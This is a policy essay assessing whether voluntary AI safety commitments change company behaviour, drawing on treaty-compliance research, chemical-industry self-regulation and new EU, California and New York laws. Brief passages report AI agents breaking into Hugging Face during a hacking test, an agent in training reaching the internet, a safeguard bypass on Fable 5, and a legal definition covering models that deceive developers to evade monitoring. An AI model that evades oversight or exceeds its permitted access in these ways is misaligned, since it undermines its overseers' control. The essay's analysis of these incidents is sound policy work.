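The G7 Research Group gives a government full marks even if it would have acted without the summit. Most checks on companies have the same weakness. A company is more likely to sign a promise if it already does what the promise requires, or plans to, so a high rate of compliance may show only that governments invited companies that would have done these things anyway.

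A compliance rate can overstate how much a promise changed. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten firms promise to publish a safety report. Six already publish one, and a year later eight do. Compliance is 80%, but at most two firms started publishing because of the promise. Now suppose that four similar firms refused to sign, that none of them had a report at the start, and that one has since published one. Four of the signatories also had no report at the start, so a fair guess is that one of those four would have published anyway. On that guess, the promise changed the behaviour of one firm in ten.

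A low compliance rate can also understate a promise's effect. If none of the ten firms had a report at the start and four have one now, the promise may have changed what those four did, even though compliance is only 40%.

### Easy promises and hard ones

Scholars of international treaties argued about this problem in the 1990s. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states generally keep their agreements and seldom break them on purpose. They attributed apparent violations often to ambiguous wording, a lack of the money or administrative control needed to comply, or changes that take years to carry out. They admitted that nobody could prove the general claim and offered it as a useful starting assumption. One of their reasons was that officials follow an existing rule by default, because deciding again whether to obey it takes time and effort, and anyone who wants to break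 it has to persuade the others.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was high but thought it showed very little, because states choose what to attempt and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to violate. They gave the example of a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts to find out whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She finds no more than in a district that made no cuts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. Downs and colleagues therefore proposed judging a treaty by its "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

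A model of two countries cutting tariffs shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Both countries gain if both cut, but each can gain more for a while by cheating, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get larger. In the model, the threat of retaliation for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut larger than about 37%. States that are unwilling to punish one another will therefore tend to sign shallow agreements and have little trouble keeping them.

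Downs and colleagues point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members made large cuts in the chemicals it covers but had made most of them before ratifying it. The naval treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and states deliberately cheated on it. It limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, and two American ones came closer to 36,000. Downs and colleagues conceded that a few later arms-control treaties seemed to require large changes in behavior and had worked without enforcement. But they questioned how much these treaties had changed, because the Soviet Union had since collapsed and nobody could say what it would have built without them.

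Chayes and Chayes had already answered part of this criticism. They wrote that a loose agreement may be all that states will accept at first, and that it can be the start of more serious efforts. They also acknowledged that compliance does not guarantee results. Members of the international whaling convention fully obeyed its quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. Similarly, an AI company could keep strictly to its thresholds and still fail to prevent harm if it had set them too high.

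Both theories are about treaties between states, and Chayes and Chayes rely partly on a sense of legal obligation that no Seoul signatory has, but the Seoul record fits the argument about depth fairly well. Most signatories published a document, which takes little effort. Several leading companies have loosened their promise to halt work on a valuable model, a step that could lose a company a lot of money, and they have faced no penalty for doing so.

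The more innocent explanations account for some of the failures. Few companies have stated how much risk they would accept, perhaps because nobody has good methods for measuring it. But neither ambiguity nor lack of capacity explains why eight signatories have no framework. The promise to publish one was clear, and Mistral and Z.ai can presumably write one, since they can build large AI models. The companies that signed in May 2024 have also had two and a half years to do it.

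### The rush before Paris

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed frameworks when they signed at Seoul (METR, 2024). Nine other signatories have published their first framework since the summit. One of them, Magic, published its policy in 2024 but appeared on the list of signatories only in February 2025, so its framework should not be counted as an effect of signing. Although 12 of the 20 signatories have complied, signing can therefore have led to a first framework at eight companies at most.

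The timing is the best evidence that the promises changed what several companies did. Of the seven original signatories that published a first framework after Seoul, six did so in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. If each of the seven had picked one of the nine months between the two summits at random, the chance of at least six landing in the final month would have been about one in 84,000. The real chance was much higher, because companies do not choose dates at random and they watch one another. But something evidently made several of them act at once, and the deadline is the obvious candidate. The six (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) are based in three countries and have quite different businesses, which makes a coincidence of internal plans less likely.

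Expected EU rules could also have played a part. The EU was preparing a code of practice for the most powerful models, and companies that planned to sell there knew they would probably need some kind of framework. This may explain why several had one nearly ready. It explains the date less well, because the EU did not publish its code until July. Mistral also fits this explanation poorly, since as a French company it had more reason than most to prepare for EU rules, but it published nothing. A company can satisfy a regulator with a document the public never sees, so the EU rules better explain why companies wrote frameworks than why they published them.

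The promise may also have affected only when companies published their policies. A company that had planned to publish in the summer of 2025 may have done so a few months earlier to avoid looking bad in Paris. DeepSeek never signed but still published a policy in late 2026, so signing was not essential. However, that was almost two years after the Paris summit, and one company is a poor guide to what the others would have done.

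The count could also understate the effect of the summits as a whole. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, a month after Bletchley, and Google published its own in the month of the Seoul summit. The British government had asked both companies to describe policies of this kind before Bletchley. If that request or the approaching Seoul summit encouraged them to write their frameworks, they should not be counted as companies that would have done so anyway.

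The evidence that the Seoul commitments changed what companies do with their models is much weaker. The clearest case of a framework restraining a company came in August 2026, when OpenAI held back work on Astra because the model might have reached a threshold. But OpenAI had its first framework before Seoul. xAI wrote its first framework for the Paris deadline, released a model that exceeded some of the framework's thresholds, and then deleted those thresholds.

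### Scoring the White House promises

The 2023 White House promises have the most detailed scores of any set of voluntary AI commitments. There were eight of them. Companies promised to:

- test their models by attacking them, using both staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people identify AI-generated sound and images
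- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- support the use of AI on large problems, such as climate change and disease

The average score of 53% given earlier comes from the study by Wang and colleagues. Two of the researchers separately scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They blamed many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the promises. For example, companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how.

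Some figures differ within the paper by Wang and colleagues. The average for protecting model weights is 17% in the abstract and main text but 23% in the table of scores. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, an American software company, which has full marks in the table but zero in the text. Model-weight security is the worst result of the eight either way. Anthropic and Microsoft also tie with OpenAI in the text but score 80% and 73% in the table of individual indicators, so the order of the leading companies is not very reliable. OpenAI is first or joint first, and Apple last, in every version.

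The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies about 40%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with about 43% for those that signed that September. These gaps don't by themselves show that signing early or joining the Forum made companies behave better.

But these are nearly the same companies. Seven signed in July 2023, and six of them were Forum members by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed two months later. This suggests that signing early did little by itself, though Inflection is only one company. Wang and colleagues suspected that the promises matched what the first group was already doing. The Forum's members are also mostly very large companies, which have more staff to do the work and to write about it.

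Companies could earn some of the points without changing what they did. All 16 got credit for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same consortium, which an American government agency had set up. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they did not make models that produce either. Without the five indicators for forum membership and labelling, the average falls from 53% to about 45%, although a few companies had earned their labelling points. Part of the search also covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, up to six months before anyone signed.

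The scores can be too low or too high. A zero may mean only that the company published no evidence, so it does not prove a breach. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other actions worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of sexual exploitation.

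Overlapping promises make it even harder to tell what caused a company's actions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information with the government, because of their August 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. By then both companies had also taken part in the Bletchley summit and signed the Seoul commitments. The agreements could count as a success for any of the three promises, or for none if the companies wanted the government's help with testing anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that, six months after signing, companies report what they had done about each promise, partly to show whether the companies had changed anything.

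### Evidence from the chemical industry

AI researchers have few companies to compare and little data beyond what those companies choose to release. The American chemical industry is a better place to look for an effect of voluntary promises, because the law requires plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners belong to a voluntary scheme.

The US chemical industry's trade association launched a similar scheme, Responsible Care, in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Members had to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets, as they did under the Seoul commitments. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of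 waste but did not specify how much, so a company could arguably have complied by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the first decade.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and industry. Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join, whereas the usual worry about AI promises is that the best-prepared companies sign first. King and Lenox suggested that poor performers had more to gain, since membership offered useful advice and some protection from criticism.

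Members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, so we can't safely say that the scheme made pollution worse. But they found no sign that it had helped members improve faster. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at that total could have declared the scheme a success.

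Research on accidents is more favourable to the scheme. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. To account for firms choosing whether to join, they used regulators' pressure on firms over pollution, which makes a firm more likely to join but should not otherwise affect accidents. If that pressure also made managers more careful about safety, the estimate is too high. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate.

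The results may differ because a company suffers directly when its own plant explodes, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A voluntary code may be good at helping companies do what is already in their interest. If so, AI promises should do more for the security of model weights, which are among a company's most valuable assets, than for the halt pledge.

Outside checks do not guarantee better results either. In 2005 Responsible Care began requiring its members to be certified by an independent body. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared the change in accidents at members' plants with the change elsewhere, using records from 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. Accidents are rare, so the data might not reveal a small benefit. But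 the result gives reason to doubt that audits alone would fix the problems with the G7 reports or the Seoul frameworks.

### Why a company might keep its word

Nobody can sue a company for breaking its Seoul promises, so any effect they have must come from other kinds of pressure.

Reputation is the most obvious reason for companies to adopt a voluntary code. According to Nash, trade associations have tended to adopt environmental codes in industries that the public or the government considers untrustworthy or unsafe. In the chemical industry, an accident at one firm could also harm other firms, and Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm decreased after the industry set up a body to regulate itself. A code can therefore protect reputations, but it is less clear that it improves conduct, because a careless firm may benefit from the same protection. King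 and Lenox described this risk as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike.

Public criticism of AI companies has had mixed results. Google named some of its outside testers only when 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a promise. But the Midas Project's failing grades had no visible effect on the companies that had missed the Paris deadline. None of them had published a framework by the end of 2025.

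Customers could apply pressure more directly by making a promise binding in their contracts with suppliers. Some of the companies that filed G7 reports said they had business customers in mind, but there is little sign that such customers have insisted on a good safety framework. Cohere and IBM sell mainly to businesses, so they should have been among the first to feel this pressure. Cohere published one of the weakest frameworks, and IBM published none. Their customers may care more about privacy and reliability than about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments also buy a lot of software and could refuse to buy from a company without a framework.

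A promise can also help staff who object to a company's decision, because they can point to a rule that their managers have already accepted. Chayes and Chayes give an example from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration was developing defences against nuclear missiles and a treaty limited what it could test. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check every proposed test against detailed rules, and the unit applied them conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. AI companies are in much the same position when they judge their own models against their own thresholds. This may well restrain them, but outsiders have to take that largely on trust.

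Companies also copy one another, which makes a promise's effect harder to measure. King and Lenox found that the chemical industry as a whole cut its emissions faster after Responsible Care began, but that the improvement came from firms outside the scheme. They suggested that the scheme may have drawn critics' attention to those firms. Similarly, DeepSeek may have written its policy partly because its competitors had one. If so, the Seoul commitments deserve some of the credit, but a comparison of signatories with non-signatories would count DeepSeek's policy as evidence against them. There is good evidence of copying among the leading developers, whose frameworks describe very similar dangers. But weaker rules can spread in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI made an exception based on its rivals' behaviour. Ten months later Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, also citing competitors,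 though nobody has shown that the first decision influenced the second.

The last source of pressure is fear of regulation. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) write that regulators in Japan and Europe can use the threat of stricter rules to persuade firms to join voluntary programmes. They also describe a Mexican programme in which a factory certified as clean can delay inspections and possible fines. The White House promises were similarly tied to regulation, since companies said they would keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

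The evidence does not neatly fit the idea that companies keep their promises mainly because they fear regulation. American regulation became less likely in January 2025, yet four American companies published their first frameworks the following month, so fear of rules at home is a poor explanation for the rush before the Paris summit. When Anthropic weakened its halt pledge a year later, it did mention a political climate hostile to regulation, but its main argument was about competitors.

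The nuclear industry shows how much difference a government regulator can make to self-regulation. American power companies regulate themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees considered highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that the institute, unlike Responsible Care, had a regulator to turn to. Twice, it passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

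## From voluntary promises to law, and to further promises

When companies signed the Seoul commitments, no AI regulator could have ordered a shutdown. The European Commission has since gained powers of that kind, and California's attorney general can at least sue for fines. Both enforce rules built around the safety framework. Companies have also continued to make voluntary promises, including at least four new sets in 2026.

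### The framework as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act is binding and requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among these risks. The Act leaves most of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while those that refuse to sign have to satisfy the Commission some other way.

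Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that requires a framework.

A signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five working days of adopting it. It must also send a report on each model by the time it puts that model on the EU market. The public is entitled only to summaries, and only where publishing them would help to assess or reduce the risks.

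The Code goes further than the Seoul text on who is responsible for what inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code divides responsibility for risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company must state in its framework who holds each responsibility, and must give those people staff, money, information and computing power. The study concentrates on this division because it is the part of the commitment that most needs clarification, so the Code also has some vague wording. However, someone now has the authority to settle disagreements between a company and the AI Office about what the Code requires.

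The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct a problem or withdraw the model, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

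The AI Office may struggle to use these powers because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The UK institute, which cannot impose fines, has more than 100 technical staff.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is closer to the Seoul text because it makes companies publish a framework. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. These limits probably exclude small Seoul signatories such as Magic and Inflection. The framework has to cover thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment and the risks from using models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million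 for each violation.

SB 53 also addresses a weakness exposed when two Seoul signatories, Google DeepMind and xAI, loosened their frameworks in 2025 without clearly explaining why. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days, though a poor justification might still be enough.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators have taken up a bill on the same subject, SB 315.

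| | Seoul commitments | EU Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the framework | The public | The AI Office, with limited public summaries | The public | The public |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | None | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
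| Enforceable from | Never | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws sets the common threshold that governments failed to agree on after Seoul, so a company in California still chooses its own.

### From "as appropriate" to 72 hours

Incident reporting is probably the clearest example of what a law can add. Under Action 4 of the G7 Code, developers should "work towards" reporting incidents and share information "as appropriate". The G7 did not define an incident, say who must receive reports or set a deadline. A developer could wait a year after a serious failure, tell only two competitors and still claim to have complied.

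California's legislators filled in all three gaps. Under SB 53, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured
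- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened. If a company discovered a reportable incident on the morning of 1 March and recognised it as one at once, it would have until 4 March to tell New York and until 16 March to tell California. But if its engineers took two weeks to decide whether the event qualified, the New York deadline could fall after the Californian one.

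Signatories of the EU Code have two days to make a first report on serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people's health, rights or property.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which was an early but awkward test of these rules. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reports. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The break-in came shortly before the Office could enforce anything, and it is unclear whether the Code's reporting duty covers a model in an internal test.

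OpenAI would also have had a good argument that SB 53 did not require it to report the break-in. Nobody is known to have been injured, the agents were taking part in a hacking test, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A precise definition makes a failure to report easier to prove, but it also lets a company stay silent about a serious event that falls outside it. The G7's wording is vague, but its intent covered the Hugging Face case.

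### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about OpenAI's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was also an early test of SB 53, which requires large developers in California to follow the frameworks they publish. This time the watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its own framework.

Fortune reported that OpenAI denied the allegation and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint therefore does not establish a breach. It also depends on ambiguous wording in OpenAI's framework, so a court would face the same problem of interpretation as outside critics. Unlike those critics, the attorney general can demand evidence, and OpenAI would have to defend its reading before a judge.

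If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, it has a reason to promise less in it. The attorney general would find it harder to penalize a developer that wrote "we may pause" than one that wrote "we will pause". SB 53 limits this problem by listing what a framework must cover, but it sets no standard for how strict the contents must be.

Anthropic dealt with the problem in December 2025 by publishing a compliance framework for California and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Two months later it revised the voluntary policy to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. An outsider who wanted to challenge that change under SB 53 would first have to show that the compliance framework contained a similar promise. The arrangement is sensible for a company that wants to promise more than the law requires, but the additional promises remain as easy to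 withdraw as before.

### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it or a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was the most forceful government action so far, and it did not rest on any safety framework or summit promise. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

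The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Because these controls govern who may receive sensitive American technology, officials did not have to show that Anthropic had missed a test or crossed a threshold.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the model found a few minor weaknesses that were already known and that other public models could also find. This is only Anthropic's account, and the company had a lot of money at stake. The government may have had evidence that it did not share.

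In the weeks before the launch, the US government and the UK institute had both helped test Fable's safeguards. For this model, Anthropic had done roughly what the Bletchley participants wanted, but it made no difference. The US government had no agreed procedure for deciding whether a worrying result justified a recall.

Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the restrictions ended on 30 June. The week before, the government had let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had announced it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a safeguard failure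 is.

An order based on law thus led Anthropic to make another voluntary promise, clearer than the one it had made at Bletchley. The threat of a second shutdown gives the company a strong reason to keep it. But the episode is a poor model for regulation. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear" and based on technical facts. The EU's powers are closer to that standard because the Act sets out who can demand what and on which grounds.

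### The promises of 2026

The New Delhi pledges of February cover usage data and testing in more languages. They are in one respect easier to judge than much of the Seoul text, because an outsider can check whether a company has published the data. But a company could keep both pledges and still release a model that helps people make weapons.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its four points centre on internal controls and independent audits. Meta signed even though it had refused the EU Code and has never filed a G7 report.

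The September text had no dates. In December the companies and a White House task force agreed on some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

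These are the most specific deadlines in any of the voluntary rounds since Seoul, and the companies have weeks to meet them, compared with nine months for the Seoul signatories. They are also modest, because some of the companies already have safety teams and the commitments do not specify when an auditor must finish or whether the result will be public. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that the consequences of missing one are unknown. On that evidence, they are binding only in that a company would be embarrassed to miss one.

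The Paris Call of 9 November, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is broader. In it, governments and companies commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, building on existing ones. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make it easier to compare one company's tests with another's. They cite the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork but do not mention that some companies had not kept the Seoul commitments.

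One of those companies, Mistral, signed. It had still not published its Seoul framework in June 2026, but in November it promised to work on a common one.

Two qualifications weaken the developers' promise on outside testing. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that changes nothing can plausibly say it has complied, which makes the promise about as shallow as one can be, in the sense that Downs and colleagues used for treaties.

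The promise on shutdowns is firmer. In Paris, developers committed to having mechanisms that can stop a model they control, including during training and internal use. OpenAI's September pause showed why it matters to cover training, since the agent that reached the internet was still being trained. But the developers did not promise to use these mechanisms, whereas at Seoul companies said, however loosely, when they would halt.

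Sources disagree on how many states and companies signed the declaration. The Dutch government lists nine states, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk.

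The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December after talks King Charles convened in Scotland, are vaguer still. One of the ten is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the announcement by the charity that ran the talks, the aim was to set out values against which people might judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation.

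It is unclear who has agreed to the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but Faisal (2026) writes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the document has no list of signatories. Ditchley's announcement refers to companies whose staff took part, which is not the same as signing. It would be difficult to accuse a company of breaking the principles unless it had publicly adopted them.

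| Promise | Deadline | What an outsider can check | Who monitors it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | February 2025, to publish a framework | Whether the framework exists and what it contains | Nobody officially |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Whether a company has announced an auditor and a timetable | Auditors and board committees that the companies choose |
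| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | Published test results, once there is a standard format | Nobody named |
| Dumfries House, December 2026 | None | Very little | Nobody |

Of the later texts, only the White House accord improves on Seoul's deadlines. None repeats Seoul's most useful feature, a public document in which each company sets its own thresholds and says what it will do if they are reached.

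### Preparing for law or putting it off

Supporters of voluntary promises often argue that such promises prepare the way for law. The best evidence is California's SB 53. In its opening findings, legislators noted that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law made publication compulsory. It was presumably easier to require a document that several large companies had already written than to invent a new one.

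People also carried ideas from one process to the other. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley, chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the EU Code.

The G7 questionnaire offers a rough measure of the overlap. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) describes a comparison by CeSIA, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 refer to matters covered by the EU rules. Of those, 58% aligned strongly or partially with the rules, or about 46% of all the questions, and "partial" may overstate the match. The OECD wrote version 2.0 after the EU had published its Code, so some of the overlap probably comes from the law's influence on the voluntary questionnaire.

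The promises helped to fill in the content of these laws, but there is little sign that they caused them. Legislators had begun before the companies signed anything in Seoul. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before Seoul. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, dates from February 2024. It would have required a written safety protocol, but the governor vetoed it that September.

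Critics fear that promises instead give governments an excuse to delay regulation. The United States is the best example. In 2023 companies said they would keep their White House promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Three years later the White House obtained another set of promises, and Duball reports that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Some supporters like the accord for that reason. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open.

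Companies have also tried to use voluntary agreements in place of legal duties. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to California's governor proposing that the state treat developers as compliant with its rules if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU Code is backed by a binding law, but the federal option would have let a company satisfy California's rules with an agreement it could leave.

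Even so, it is hard to show that the promises delayed a federal law, because there might not have been one anyway. President Trump opposed AI regulation before the September accord existed, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. His administration would probably not have regulated frontier models even if the companies had refused to sign. The promises may have made inaction look more respectable, which is a smaller effect than the critics suggest but still a harmful one.

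The argument about delay is also harder to make against the companies as a group now that several are asking for laws. LaCasse notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both set out their views on regulation shortly before Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates urged Congress to create a separate AI regulator. Amodei's plan, in the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, is the most relevant to the halt pledge. He wants the government to be able to block risky training, and developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use regulation to protect the leading companies.

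Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could afford compliance more easily than a new competitor could. But Amodei's numbers show why a company might sincerely want a law. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and it is prepared to accept one at least four times as long if its competitors have to wait too.
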